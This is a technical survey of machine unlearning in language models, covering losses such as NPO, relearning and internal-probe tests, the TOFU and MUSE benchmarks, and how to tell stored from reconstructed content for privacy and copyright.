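Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent, which trains a model to increase its penalty on the unwanted text, soon destroyed general performance and turned the output to gibberish. The penalty for a token, $-\log p$, has no upper limit. Cutting the token's probability from 1 to 0.01 raises the penalty by 4.6. Cutting it again to 0.0001 raises it by another 4.6, although by then the model would hardly ever write the token. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability just as strongly after the model has stopped giving the answer. A developer can stop training early, but the right time to stop varied unpredictably from case to case.

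Their replacement, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected answers, which here are the ones to forget. For a question $x$ with answer $y$, let $r$ compare the answer's current probability with its original one:

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^\beta)\big]$$

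Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and the average is over the forget set. Training lowers the loss by shrinking $r$. The 1 inside the logarithm keeps the loss from going below zero. Without it, the loss could fall without limit, as in gradient ascent.

The effect on each step is to multiply the gradient-ascent update by a weight,

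$$W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}.$$

At the start $r = 1$ and $W = 1$, so NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. If $\beta = 1$, an answer that has become a hundred times less probable has a weight of 0.02, and training almost stops lowering its probability. If $\beta = 0.1$, its weight is still 0.77. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO converges to gradient ascent.

Developers usually add a retain term, which is the ordinary training loss on examples the model should keep:

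$$L = L_{\text{NPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily damage to those examples counts. Zhang and colleagues tested the combination on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to remove some. When the task was to remove 10% of the authors, only NPO with the retain term came close to a retrained model's behaviour on the deleted questions while preserving most other abilities.

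Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 also brought the model closer to the retrained one on the deleted questions, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the retain term preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the particulars, so the model writes a fluent answer with the wrong names. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 made the match worse, perhaps because the retain term outweighed the NPO term.

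### What the loss leaves open

These terms depend only on the probabilities of certain answers to certain questions, and many settings of the weights produce the same probabilities. Some of those settings no longer encode the information about an invented author, while others leave it intact and keep it out of the output through a small change in the later layers. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, notes that methods of this kind rely on the assumption that a model's answers to test questions are sufficient evidence of what information it still contains.

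Minimizing the probability of every deleted answer can also be the wrong target, because it goes further than retraining would. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, measured the probabilities a retrained model assigns to the deleted answers and found that they varied widely, because some answers are easier to predict from the remaining data than others.

One TOFU question is which book was most influenced by an invented author's father, a radiologist. The original model gives the correct answer, *Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle*. The retrained model makes up *The X-Ray of Shadows*, a sensible guess from the word "radiologist". A collapsed model writes "keen keen keen keen", which scores best of the three under the gradient-ascent objective. Lu and colleagues instead reward answers that a classifier cannot trace to the deleted author's data, and *The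 X-Ray of Shadows* scores best on that measure.

### Two explanations for one answer

Suppose a developer uses NPO to remove the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father, and the model later names Xavier anyway. NPO may have left a trace of the deleted statement in the weights, or the model may have worked out the answer from the facts about Camila. The output is the same either way, but the developer would need a better unlearning method in the first case and a larger forget set in the second. The same ambiguity made it hard to tell whether models had reinvented Dijkstra's algorithm or remembered it.

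Researchers usually look for leftover traces by relearning, which means training the unlearned model a little further to see whether the content returns. One often-cited result concerns RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal states when it reads text on an unwanted subject. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that RMU cut a model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 64.4% to 29.9%, and that training on five examples from outside the forget set brought accuracy back to 62.4%. Five examples cannot teach the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so most of that information must have remained in the weights.

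The inference is weaker when the model is fine-tuned on more examples. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on other, unseen TOFU questions. They attribute this to accidental regularities in how the questions were written. Whatever the cause, an unlearned model that improved in the same way would appear to be recovering the removed content.

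A prompt can also supply answers. Some researchers use software to search for a string of tokens that brings back suppressed knowledge when placed before a question. Feng and colleagues calculated that a string of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 needed to specify the right choices for 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions. That capacity alone does not show that such a string carries the answers. But a string they found using a model that had memorized the test raised the accuracy of an ordinary model, which had never undergone unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

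A failure to relearn is also ambiguous, because unlearning may have removed the content or just damaged the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), three badly damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B regained almost nothing because they never recovered from the damage unlearning had caused. Someone looking only at the recovery figures might have ranked them among the most thorough deletions.

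### Facts that cannot teach one another

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a relearning test that avoids teaching the model the facts it is tested on. They randomly split facts that reveal nothing about each other into two groups, $T$ and $V$. The developer applies unlearning to both groups. The tester then retrains the model on $T$ and measures its accuracy on $V$.

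If unlearning has only suppressed such facts, retraining on $T$ should also bring back those in $V$. If the facts in $V$ are gone, retraining on $T$ cannot restore them, because one stranger's birthday doesn't reveal another's. Any facts in $V$ that the model recovers must therefore come from its own weights. The tester can also retrain on hundreds of facts, whereas earlier tests had to stop after a few to avoid giving away answers.

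The underlying definition of removal is strict. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way.

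Deeb and Roger tested this mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. Three sets of facts came from the model's original training: dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. On all three, retraining the model on 628 questions after unlearning raised its accuracy on 157 others to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

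That ratio somewhat overstates the recovery, because the questions have four options and random guessing gets a quarter of them right. If the original model scored 80%, guessing alone would give a ratio of 31%. A ratio of 88% would then mean a score of about 70%, or 83% of the original's margin over guessing, which is still most of the information.

The fourth set consisted of random birthdays for invented people, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU again left most of them recoverable. For the other two methods, the ratio was below 35%, about what complete removal would give. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, which would be a ratio of 31% to 35% if the original model scored above 90%.

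An earlier draft reported successful recovery on the birthdays too. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and some people turned out to be in the data twice with different birthdays. The result changed once Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates.

The test found the least on the one set whose facts are certain to be independent. The researchers favour the explanation that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than original training does, making them easier to remove. To check that the test can find birthdays known to be present, they taught a model birthdays using only the lower half of its layers, then unlearned them using only the upper half, so the lower half still held them. Accuracy fell to 35% after unlearning, and retraining on $T$ brought it back to 83%.

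The three other sets have a different weakness. Even if the facts in $T$ and $V$ reveal little about each other, the model may be able to infer them from the rest of its knowledge. One of the dates is the year Juan Carlos became King of Spain. A model that had lost this date could still work it out if it knew that he succeeded Franco as head of state and that Franco died in 1975. The 88% therefore shows that the information survived somewhere in the weights, though not always in a trace of the deleted fact itself. Leftover traces probably account for most of the recovery, since it was similar on exam questions and technical details that are harder to infer.

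The design also does not work for abilities such as programming, because there is no way to divide them into parts that don't help with each other. A method that hid each fact differently might pass the test without removing anything.

Later researchers have adopted the test. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) uses it to measure how well its own unlearning method resists recovery. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tries to avoid leftover traces by training a new model from random weights to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one. Information that never affects those outputs cannot pass to the new model. The paper compares relearning in these distilled models with relearning in models trained on filtered data, and concludes that distillation makes unlearning more robust. However, training another model uses much of the computation saved by not retraining.

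### Looking for the answer inside the model

Relearning tests change the model to examine it. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the forgotten content in the internal states of 398 public models. Each model had unlearned a tenth of the TOFU authors by one of eight methods.

The J-Access measure uses questions that point to a forgotten author without naming them. As the model processes a question, J-Access takes its internal states from the middle and later layers and estimates which words each state would lead to after passing through the rest of the network. It does this by multiplying the state by a matrix $J$, which records how much a small change at that layer alters a later one, on average over ordinary text. If part of the author's name is among the ten highest-ranked tokens at any of the chosen points, the author counts as accessible. The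 audit uses only questions where the model's answer did not include the name.

Some names would turn up even in a model that had never read about the author. Song and colleagues therefore put each score on a scale between two reference models:

$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{retrained}}}$$

Each $A$ is the share of questions on which the author was accessible. A score of 0 matches a model trained on the retained data only, and a score of 1 matches the model before unlearning. These are the results for four of the eight methods:

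| Method | Models with more access than the retrained one | Median J-Access |
|---|---|---|
| Training to reply "I don't know" | 100% | 1.00 |
| RMU | 83% | 0.88 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 85% | 0.62 |
| NPO | 46% | 0.00 |
| All eight methods | 85% | 0.69 |

The typical model had moved less than a third of the way from the original towards the retrained one. In models trained to say "I don't know", the name was typically as accessible as before. The typical NPO model was level with the retrained one, a far better result than the method's fading updates might suggest. Settings mattered too, since scores varied widely among models unlearned by the same method.

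Song and colleagues then trained a sample of the models again on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others, much as Deeb and Roger had done, and subtracted the gains of a retrained model given the same treatment. Models with higher J-Access recovered more (a rank correlation of 0.35) and needed fewer training steps (−0.70). A version of the measure that also covered words from the answers had a correlation of 0.71 with the amount recovered. Among models that had passed the usual tests of behaviour, where an extra check would be most useful, the correlation with recovery was only 0.18.

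The measure could not predict which facts would return. It scored between 0.50 and 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing. The researchers suggest that unlearning often blocks a route that many facts share, so retraining on a few authors reopens it for the rest.

If high access goes with easy recovery, an obvious next step is to add a penalty for high access to the unlearning loss. When Song and colleagues raised this penalty from 0 to 10, J-Access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten answers that came back after relearning rose from 28% to 39%. A separate measure of how deeply the information had been removed hardly changed. The penalty applies only to information that the matrix $J$ detects, so training can reduce it by encoding the same information in a form that $J$ doesn't detect. The same problem arises with output probabilities, which the model computes a few layers later.

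Low J-Access can accompany real removal when the model wasn't trained to lower it. Some models unlearned by gradient ascent with a retain term had a J-Access of 0.09 and recovered only 2.5% of the answers, while others unlearned by the same method had a J-Access of 0.62 and recovered 80%. The first group also had better general performance, so damage to the models doesn't explain their low recovery. Approximate unlearning can evidently work, at least for invented authors learned by fine-tuning, but knowing which method was used is a poor guide to whether it worked.

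### Subtracting what a retrained model rebuilds

For invented authors, a retrained model recovers little, so almost any return points to a leftover. Real facts support one another, and a retrained model can recover some of them too. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, separate the two sources by giving the unlearned model and a retrained model the same further training, which does not include the deleted facts. If $R$ measures how highly a model ranks those facts among possible alternatives,

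$$\text{leakage} = \big(R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}\big)_{\text{unlearned}} - \big(R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}\big)_{\text{retrained}}.$$

Suppose the unlearned model's score rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and the retrained model's from 0.10 to 0.18. The retrained model has no trace to recover, so its gain of 0.08 is reconstruction. Subtracting this from the unlearned model's gain of 0.20 leaves 0.12, which is leakage. The subtraction assumes that an unlearned model reconstructs facts as well as a retrained one, which may not hold if unlearning has damaged the neighbouring facts.

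They worked with knowledge-graph embeddings, which are simple enough compared with language models to show how a deleted fact comes back. Each person or thing has its own list of numbers, and a fact scores well if the numbers fit together in the right way. To forget that Xavier is Wyatt's father, an unlearning method shifts the numbers for Xavier, Wyatt or both. Shifting Xavier's numbers also lowers the score for "Xavier is Camila's husband". When the developer later trains on true facts, training moves Xavier's numbers back to raise that score, which also restores the deleted fact that he is Wyatt's father.

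Fazel and colleagues tested two recent unlearning methods, and both leaked in every setting. In one setting, one method's model at first ranked the deleted facts almost as low as the retrained model did. It then regained about as much as the method had removed, on top of what the retrained model rebuilt. The researchers' own method predicts how later training will change the model and looks for an edit that will survive that training. It reduced leakage by 46–63% on one dataset and 50–82% on another, compared with the stronger of the other two methods.

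The same comparison is possible without further training. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions for models that read both pictures and text. When unlearned models got a deleted question wrong in the original order, they answered it correctly in every other order tested 25% of the time. The retrained model did so 6% of the time, so reasoning and luck can explain only about a quarter of the unlearned models' successes.

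### Forgetting too little and too much

An unlearned model can keep facts it should have lost while losing others it should have kept. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) call these problems under-forgetting and over-forgetting. They trace both to a difference between the two sets of facts: the facts to forget are few, but the model must fail on every way of asking about them, whereas the facts to keep include everything else it knows, which is too much for anyone to list.

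Their test, SUITE, covers four real topics. It includes 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart in 1986. One direct question is how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. The reverse question is which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, and an indirect question refers to "the disaster of January 1986" without naming the shuttle. Each question has 15 rewordings, and a model counts as having forgotten a fact only if none of them brings it out.

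Peleg and colleagues unlearned the topic in Llama-3.2-3B using only direct questions. After NPO, the model could still give 16% of the facts in answer to direct questions and 92% in answer to reverse ones. After RMU, the figures were 4% and 100%. The model's accuracy on questions about the shuttle's other flights and history fell from 44% to 16% with NPO and to zero with RMU. Most methods also made the model fail when asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". RMU's effect appeared whenever the word had a capital C, but not when it was in lowercase.

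Better training examples helped a great deal. The researchers added reverse questions, along with questions the model should still answer that shared the disaster's vocabulary or phrasing. The share of facts that at least one question could bring out then fell from 96% to 12% for NPO and from 16% to 4% for gradient ascent with a retain term. For the latter, accuracy on facts to keep also rose from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% before unlearning. RMU still failed on every fact. The researchers' own method, JensUn++, brought the share to zero and kept accuracy at 50.5%. It trains the model to refuse, so it is meant to suppress output, and the researchers make no claim about what the weights encode.

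SUITE has no retrained model for comparison, so a success on a rephrased question could come from a leftover trace or from reconstruction. The form of the question gives some indication of which. Nothing about spaceflight in general determines the number 73, so a model that produces it has almost certainly kept information from some document about the disaster. The reverse question is much easier to answer by reasoning. NASA flew only five shuttles in space and lost two of them, and SUITE deliberately keeps facts about the other loss, in which Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth. A model that knew this could name Challenger without any trace of the deleted facts.

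## Testing for reconstructed rather than stored content

A tester needs to know how many questions a model could answer if it had never been trained on the deleted examples, which can be measured with a reference model retrained without them. TOFU and MUSE, two widely used tests of unlearning, both include such a model. Retraining is practical in these tests because the material to forget is added to an existing model through fine-tuning, so only the fine-tuning has to be repeated without that material.

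### How TOFU scores forgetting

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. When they first tried a loose prompt, most of the authors were born in the 1970s, very often in 1975, and their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". A model could guess details like these without training on the authors, so the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' occupations and some of the words in the book titles in advance.

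"TOFU: A Task of Fictitious Unlearning for LLMs" fine-tunes models on information about 200 fictitious authors, then tries to remove the information about 2, 10 or 20 of them. It compares the resulting model with another copy that was fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

For each question $q$, GPT-4 also wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_5$ in the same form. If the correct answer is that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, a wrong one might say that she writes romance. The truth ratio compares their probabilities:

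$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} P(\hat a_j \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_j|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and the exponent keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. If the wrong answers average 0.2 per token and the correct one has 0.8, the ratio is 0.25. If the model has no preference, the ratio is 1. Maini and colleagues paraphrase the correct answer because fine-tuning makes its original wording unusually probable, and a model could lose that wording but keep the fact.

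The researchers calculate this ratio for every question about the deleted authors, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference. Let $F_U(x)$ be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at most $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the reference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between them,

$$D = \sup_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|.$$

The test converts $D$ into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU calls this p-value the forget quality. By the usual convention, a value below 0.05 means the test distinguishes the two models.

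When Maini and colleagues tried to remove two authors from a model, none of their four methods reached a forget quality of 0.05. Some methods reached it when removing more authors, but only by making the model unusable. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) later reported a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors.

A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap, so that figure does not mean that 99% of the information is gone. With two authors there are 40 questions, and the gap, $D$, has to exceed about 0.30 before the p-value falls below 0.05. With twenty authors there are 400 questions, and a gap of about 0.10 is enough. A method that left a gap of 0.2 in both cases would pass with two authors and fail with twenty.

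A model that writes gibberish can also pass, because it may give right and wrong answers equally low probabilities, which makes its ratios similar to the reference's. TOFU therefore pairs forget quality with a second score, model utility. This is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts, so it is close to zero if any one of the nine is.

### How MUSE scores forgetting

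*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses two sets of real text. The first consists of BBC articles collected after August 2023, split at random into articles to forget, articles to keep and held-out articles that the models never train on. The second consists of the Harry Potter novels as the text to forget and articles from a fan encyclopedia as the text to keep. The starting model for the news set predates the articles, and the starting model for the books was not trained on the novels.

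MUSE measures whether the model can continue passages from the deleted text and whether it can answer questions about them. It scores both from 0 to 100 using ROUGE, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

A third score measures whether someone could discover that the deleted text was once in the training data. Take one deleted article and one held-out article, and use the model's loss to judge which is less familiar to it. Let AUC be the share of such pairs in which the deleted article is the less familiar one. Then

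$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

For the retrained news model, AUC was 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected if deleted and held-out articles look alike. A negative PrivLeak means that the deleted articles are still too familiar, and a positive one that they have become suspiciously unfamiliar. These are some of the news results, with PrivLeak in percent:

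| Model | Continuing deleted passages | Questions on deleted articles | PrivLeak | Questions on kept articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO with a retain term | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |

Gradient ascent with a retain term scores 31.0 on questions about the deleted articles, well within the margin of error of the retrained model's 33.1. But its score on the articles it was supposed to keep has fallen by half, and its PrivLeak of 108.1 implies that a deleted article looks less familiar than a new one about 98% of the time. Plain gradient ascent has the best PrivLeak of the three methods, probably because it has ruined the model so thoroughly that the model responds to all articles in much the same way.

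Lee and colleagues count scores below the retrained model's as successes for passages and questions, whereas a PrivLeak score can be either too high or too low. Counting low scores as successes makes sense for an owner who wants the text gone, but it hides over-suppression, in which unlearning blocks answers that a retrained model would still give.

### What invented facts leave out

Before any fine-tuning on TOFU, Llama-2-7B could not have known anything about the dataset's fictional authors, yet its answers scored 0.36 on ROUGE, which runs from 0 to 1. Much of that score probably comes from words already in the question. The reference answer about Carmen Montenegro has ten words, "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that ends the sentence with "Romance" instead matches eight of the ten and scores 0.8 despite getting the genre wrong.

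After fine-tuning, the score was 0.98. Nearly all of the increase must have come from the training examples, since no other document mentions these people. This makes TOFU good at isolating stored detail. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

The same property makes TOFU a poor guide to regenerable content. Nothing in the remaining data determines which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, so the reference model can only guess. A method could do very well on TOFU whether it destroyed every fact that a retrained model would have inferred from other documents or left a trace of each one, because TOFU contains hardly any such facts. Maini and colleagues chose this deliberately, since they expect deletion requests to come mostly from people who appear in very few documents and doubt that forgetting a former president has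 a clear meaning.

MUSE is closer to the real problem, since its news articles and novels overlap with other text. But Lee and colleagues told GPT-4 to write questions that could not be answered from common knowledge, which removes many of the cases of interest. The retrained models still scored 33.1 on the news questions and 28.9 on the book questions, and MUSE does not separate word overlap from real knowledge in these scores. Some of the score is word overlap, since "tech entrepreneur Elon Musk" scores 50 when the correct answer is "tech entrepreneur David Sacks". Some may be real knowledge, because other BBC articles can report the same events and the fan encyclopedia describes the same characters as the novels.

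### A test in five steps

A tester who wants to tell stored content from reconstructed content could proceed as follows.

1. Decide what the deletion is for. Someone who has to remove a person's data needs to match a retrained model, while someone who wants a model to be unable to explain how to make a poison needs a fixed limit on what it can do. Anyone who chooses after seeing the scores will be tempted to pick the standard that the model meets.
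2. Sort the questions by how predictable their answers are without the forget set. People can judge this, or the tester can use a model released before the deleted text existed. The prior-aware ratio can help with verbatim text. It is best not to sort by the answers of the reference model used for scoring, because a lucky guess would then count as a predictable question.
3. Obtain a retrained reference model, preferably several, or an affordable substitute. Then check that the original model does much better than the reference. When Bordt and Pawelczyk added the answers to test questions to a model's training data, four repetitions raised its score by only about one percentage point, and 144 raised it by 19. With a difference of one point, an unlearning method that did nothing would appear to work.
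4. Put each question to both models directly, in paraphrase and in forms that require inference, and sample several answers each time. A model that no longer calls Mount Fuji a volcano, in an example from Wei and colleagues, may still know that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Sampling matters because a user can ask repeatedly. A model that gives the right answer 5% of the time will give it at least once in 20 independent tries with a probability of 64%.
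5. Compare the two models question by question, and only then calculate averages.

If both models answer the Fuji question by way of the crater, the remaining data is enough to explain the answer. If only the unlearned model does, it has probably kept something from the deleted documents.

### A worked score

Suppose a tester asks 100 questions about some deleted documents, each with four options, so that guessing scores 25%. The original model scores 90%, the retrained model 38% and the unlearned model 40%. Then

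$$90 - 38 = 52, \qquad 38 - 25 = 13, \qquad 40 - 38 = 2.$$

The deleted examples accounted for 52 points of the original score. The retrained model, which learned only from the remaining data, still scores 13 points above the 25% baseline. The unlearned model scores 2 points higher than the retrained one. A tester with no retrained model could only compare the unlearned model's 40% with the 25% baseline, and might blame the unlearning method for all 15 points.

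A retrained model could score 38% by knowing 17 answers and guessing the other 83, since about a quarter of the guesses, or 21, would be correct. It could also do so by ruling out one or two wrong options on many questions without knowing any answer for certain. Asking the same questions without options would help distinguish these two cases.

The 2-point excess is too small to mean much here, because it amounts to two questions out of 100. If the two models' results were statistically independent, the tester would need nearly 5,000 questions to bring the standard error of the difference down to one point. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces that number, because they tend to answer the same ones correctly.

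### Equal averages with different answers

Now suppose that 80 of the 100 questions are unpredictable without the deleted documents and the other 20 are predictable. The table gives the number of correct answers for the original model, the retrained model and three possible results of unlearning:

| Model | 80 unpredictable questions | 20 predictable questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 18 | 90 |
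| Retrained | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Unlearned, close match | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Unlearned, uneven | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Unlearned, near chance | 21 | 5 | 26 |

The close match behaves much like the retrained model on both kinds of question. The uneven model has the same total as the close match, only 2 points above the retrained model's. But it answers 15 more of the unpredictable questions than the retrained model and 13 fewer of the predictable ones. If it retains some of the unpredictable answers and guesses the rest, it must retain about 20 of the 80, because 20 plus a quarter of the other 60 is 35. So about a quarter of the facts that should have been removed are still there. The uneven model has also lost ordinary inferences that retraining would have preserved.

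To keep the two errors apart, the tester can add them up separately. Let $u_i$ be the unlearned model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly and $r_i$ the retrained model's. Over $n$ questions,

$$\text{leftover} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(u_i - r_i,\, 0), \qquad \text{over-suppression} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(r_i - u_i,\, 0).$$

If each model's chance is the same on all questions of one kind, the uneven model has a leftover of 0.15 and an over-suppression of 0.13. Their difference, 0.02, is the 2-point excess.

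Both sums can be above zero even for two models retrained on the same data, if their random seeds differ. The tester should therefore calculate the sums for such a pair first. If an unlearned model's sums are no larger than the pair's, this test cannot distinguish it from a retrained model. Asking one retrained model the same question many times measures the randomness of its answers, not of training, so it cannot replace this step.

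TOFU's statistical test compares whole distributions of truth ratios, which makes it stricter than a comparison of averages. But it doesn't match the ratios by question. An unlearned model that kept ten answers the reference model lacks, and lost ten that the reference could infer, might therefore still have the same distribution as the reference.

The score of 26% is close to what guessing would give, but it is 12 points below the retrained model's score. The whole shortfall comes from the predictable questions, which the model should still be able to answer, so the low score is not evidence of the most complete forgetting in the table. The method may have damaged related knowledge, or taught the model to avoid the subject while the facts remain in its weights.

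Guessing on four-option questions would get about 25% right. A model that got only 5% right would be avoiding the correct answers, which it could hardly do without information about which answers are correct. A model can also score near chance overall while avoiding the correct answer to some questions, if it gives the correct answer to others.

### Substitutes for retraining

Training GPT-4 cost over $100 million, according to a figure cited by Lu and colleagues, and one retrained model is not really enough. The guidelines for a 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition involved training and unlearning more than 500 copies of a model, which Maini and colleagues consider infeasible for language models. A developer who cannot retrain can get part of the same information from several controls.

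Before training, a developer can generate, for example, 1,000 random strings by the same procedure, pick one at random and add it to the training data. The developer then ranks all 1,000 by the probability the trained model assigns them. If the added string had no effect, its rank would be random, and it would come first in only about one of 1,000 trials. If it does come first, the model has almost certainly stored something about it. After successful unlearning, its rank should be random again. A rank consistently near the top over many trials would indicate a trace, and one near the bottom would indicate over-suppression. The test requires no retraining.

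The result may not apply to other kinds of text. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that their model memorized strings of rare tokens most easily, followed by text written by a language model, then random tokens. Repeating a string of rare tokens 16 times instead of once doubled the measured risk. Someone also has to insert the strings before training, so an outside tester cannot use this control afterward. No model can reconstruct a random string, so the strings measure only storage, as TOFU mostly does.

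Matched items are real texts of the same kind that the model never trained on, such as MUSE's held-out news articles. The model's score on questions about the matched articles, say 38%, is an estimate of how well it can do without having read an article. Lee and colleagues divided the articles at random, which makes the match credible. A tester who compares deleted articles from 2023 with new ones from 2026 may only be measuring how the news has changed. Matching also gives only a group average, so it can't show whether a model would have known a particular fact about a particular person, and many people have no suitable match.

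A developer can also divide the training data into separate parts and train a model on each. Each document is then missing from all but one of the models, and the models trained without it can serve as its reference. SISA, an exact unlearning method, already produces such models because it divides data this way. The main weakness is that each model trains on less data than a full retrained model would, so it may reconstruct less, which would make the reference score too low and the apparent leftover too high. Near-copies are also a problem, because a famous quotation will probably appear in every part. Tiwari and colleagues warn that references trained on different data take less compute but are hard to make accurate.

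Sometimes an existing model is older than the deleted material, as MUSE's starting model is for the news set. On TOFU, a statistical test using questions about deleted authors did not distinguish a model with no fine-tuning from the retrained ones. An older model is a good reference for arbitrary facts like these. It is less suitable for predictable content, because it also lacks everything else the newer model has learned.

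Researchers can also save money by running several experiments in one retraining run. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments that together changed only 1.8% of the training data, and used the original public model as the baseline. To check whether the experiments affected each other's results, they continued training a partly trained model with the experimental data, and found that the effects were negligible.

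A developer could combine unrelated deletions in the same way, but deletions of similar documents would interfere with one another. If two pages share a template, deleting both removes the near-copy that would have let the retrained model rebuild each one. That model would then reproduce too little of either page to serve as the reference for deleting that page alone.

### When a completion shows that a text was in the training data

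The same reasoning works in the other direction. An author who finds that a model can continue their article word for word may want to know whether the developer trained on it. Let $C$ be the event that the model completes the text and $T$ the event that the text was in the training data. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(T \mid C)}{P(\text{not } T \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid T)}{P(C \mid \text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)}.$$

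The first factor on the right measures how much the completion should change the author's mind. If a model completes a passage 95% of the time after training on it and 78% of the time otherwise, the factor is about 1.2. An author who started at even odds should then believe there is a 55% chance that the model trained on the passage. For ten random digits, which a model has a one in $10^{10}$ chance of guessing, the factor is nearly ten billion.

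Most real completions are more like the digits than the predictable passage. Liu and colleagues found that the text their models completed was usually in the training data, and they attribute the exceptions mainly to near-copies and simple patterns.

Near-copies in the training data make a model more likely to complete a text even when the author's own page is absent. If a model completes an unpredictable text, that is strong evidence that information about the wording reached it, but much weaker evidence of where the information came from. A model that recites a poem quoted on a thousand websites may never have trained on the publisher's page. Someone could also have deliberately added altered copies to the training data. If the text existed only in one private file, the information probably came from that file or a copy of it.

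How the tester found the completion matters too. If a model that never trained on a text has a one in a million chance of completing it correctly on each try, a tester who makes a million tries should expect about one success by luck. A prompt found by automatic search may contain much of the answer. The tester should therefore choose the texts and prompts in advance and give the same prompts to a control model that cannot have trained on the texts.

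A model's failure to complete a text is poor evidence that the text was absent from its training data, because models can recite only a small part of what they train on. An unusual failure can even suggest that the text was present. Lu and colleagues point out that if an unlearned model gives set refusals to questions about certain people, anyone can see who asked for deletion. If a model assigns one article a much lower probability than similar articles it never trained on, the difference reveals the same information.

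### Choosing the standard for a pass

For privacy, the standard depends on what the person objects to. If they have withdrawn their data, the natural standard is that the unlearned model should match the retrained one, and it can fail by scoring either higher or lower on that data. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose records helped to train a medical model. Someone who can tell that those records were in the training data may learn that the patient has the disease, even if the model never repeats any of them. The near-chance model in the worked example could fail for this reason.

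Bogen and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers often read the European right to erasure as covering trained models as well as the data, but that this interpretation is still disputed. If the person requesting erasure objects to what the model reveals, deletion has still failed when the model correctly infers that information from other people's data, even if a model retrained without the person's data would do the same.

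In copyright disputes, the retrained model is again the right comparison if a publisher objects to the use of a book without permission. If the complaint is about copying, the tester needs to examine the output, especially the worst cases. The Harry Potter model retrained without the novels still scored an average of 14.3 when continuing their passages, presumably because any two pieces of English narrative share some words in the same order. If a model with that average over 1,000 passages then recited one of them in full, the average would rise by less than 0.1.

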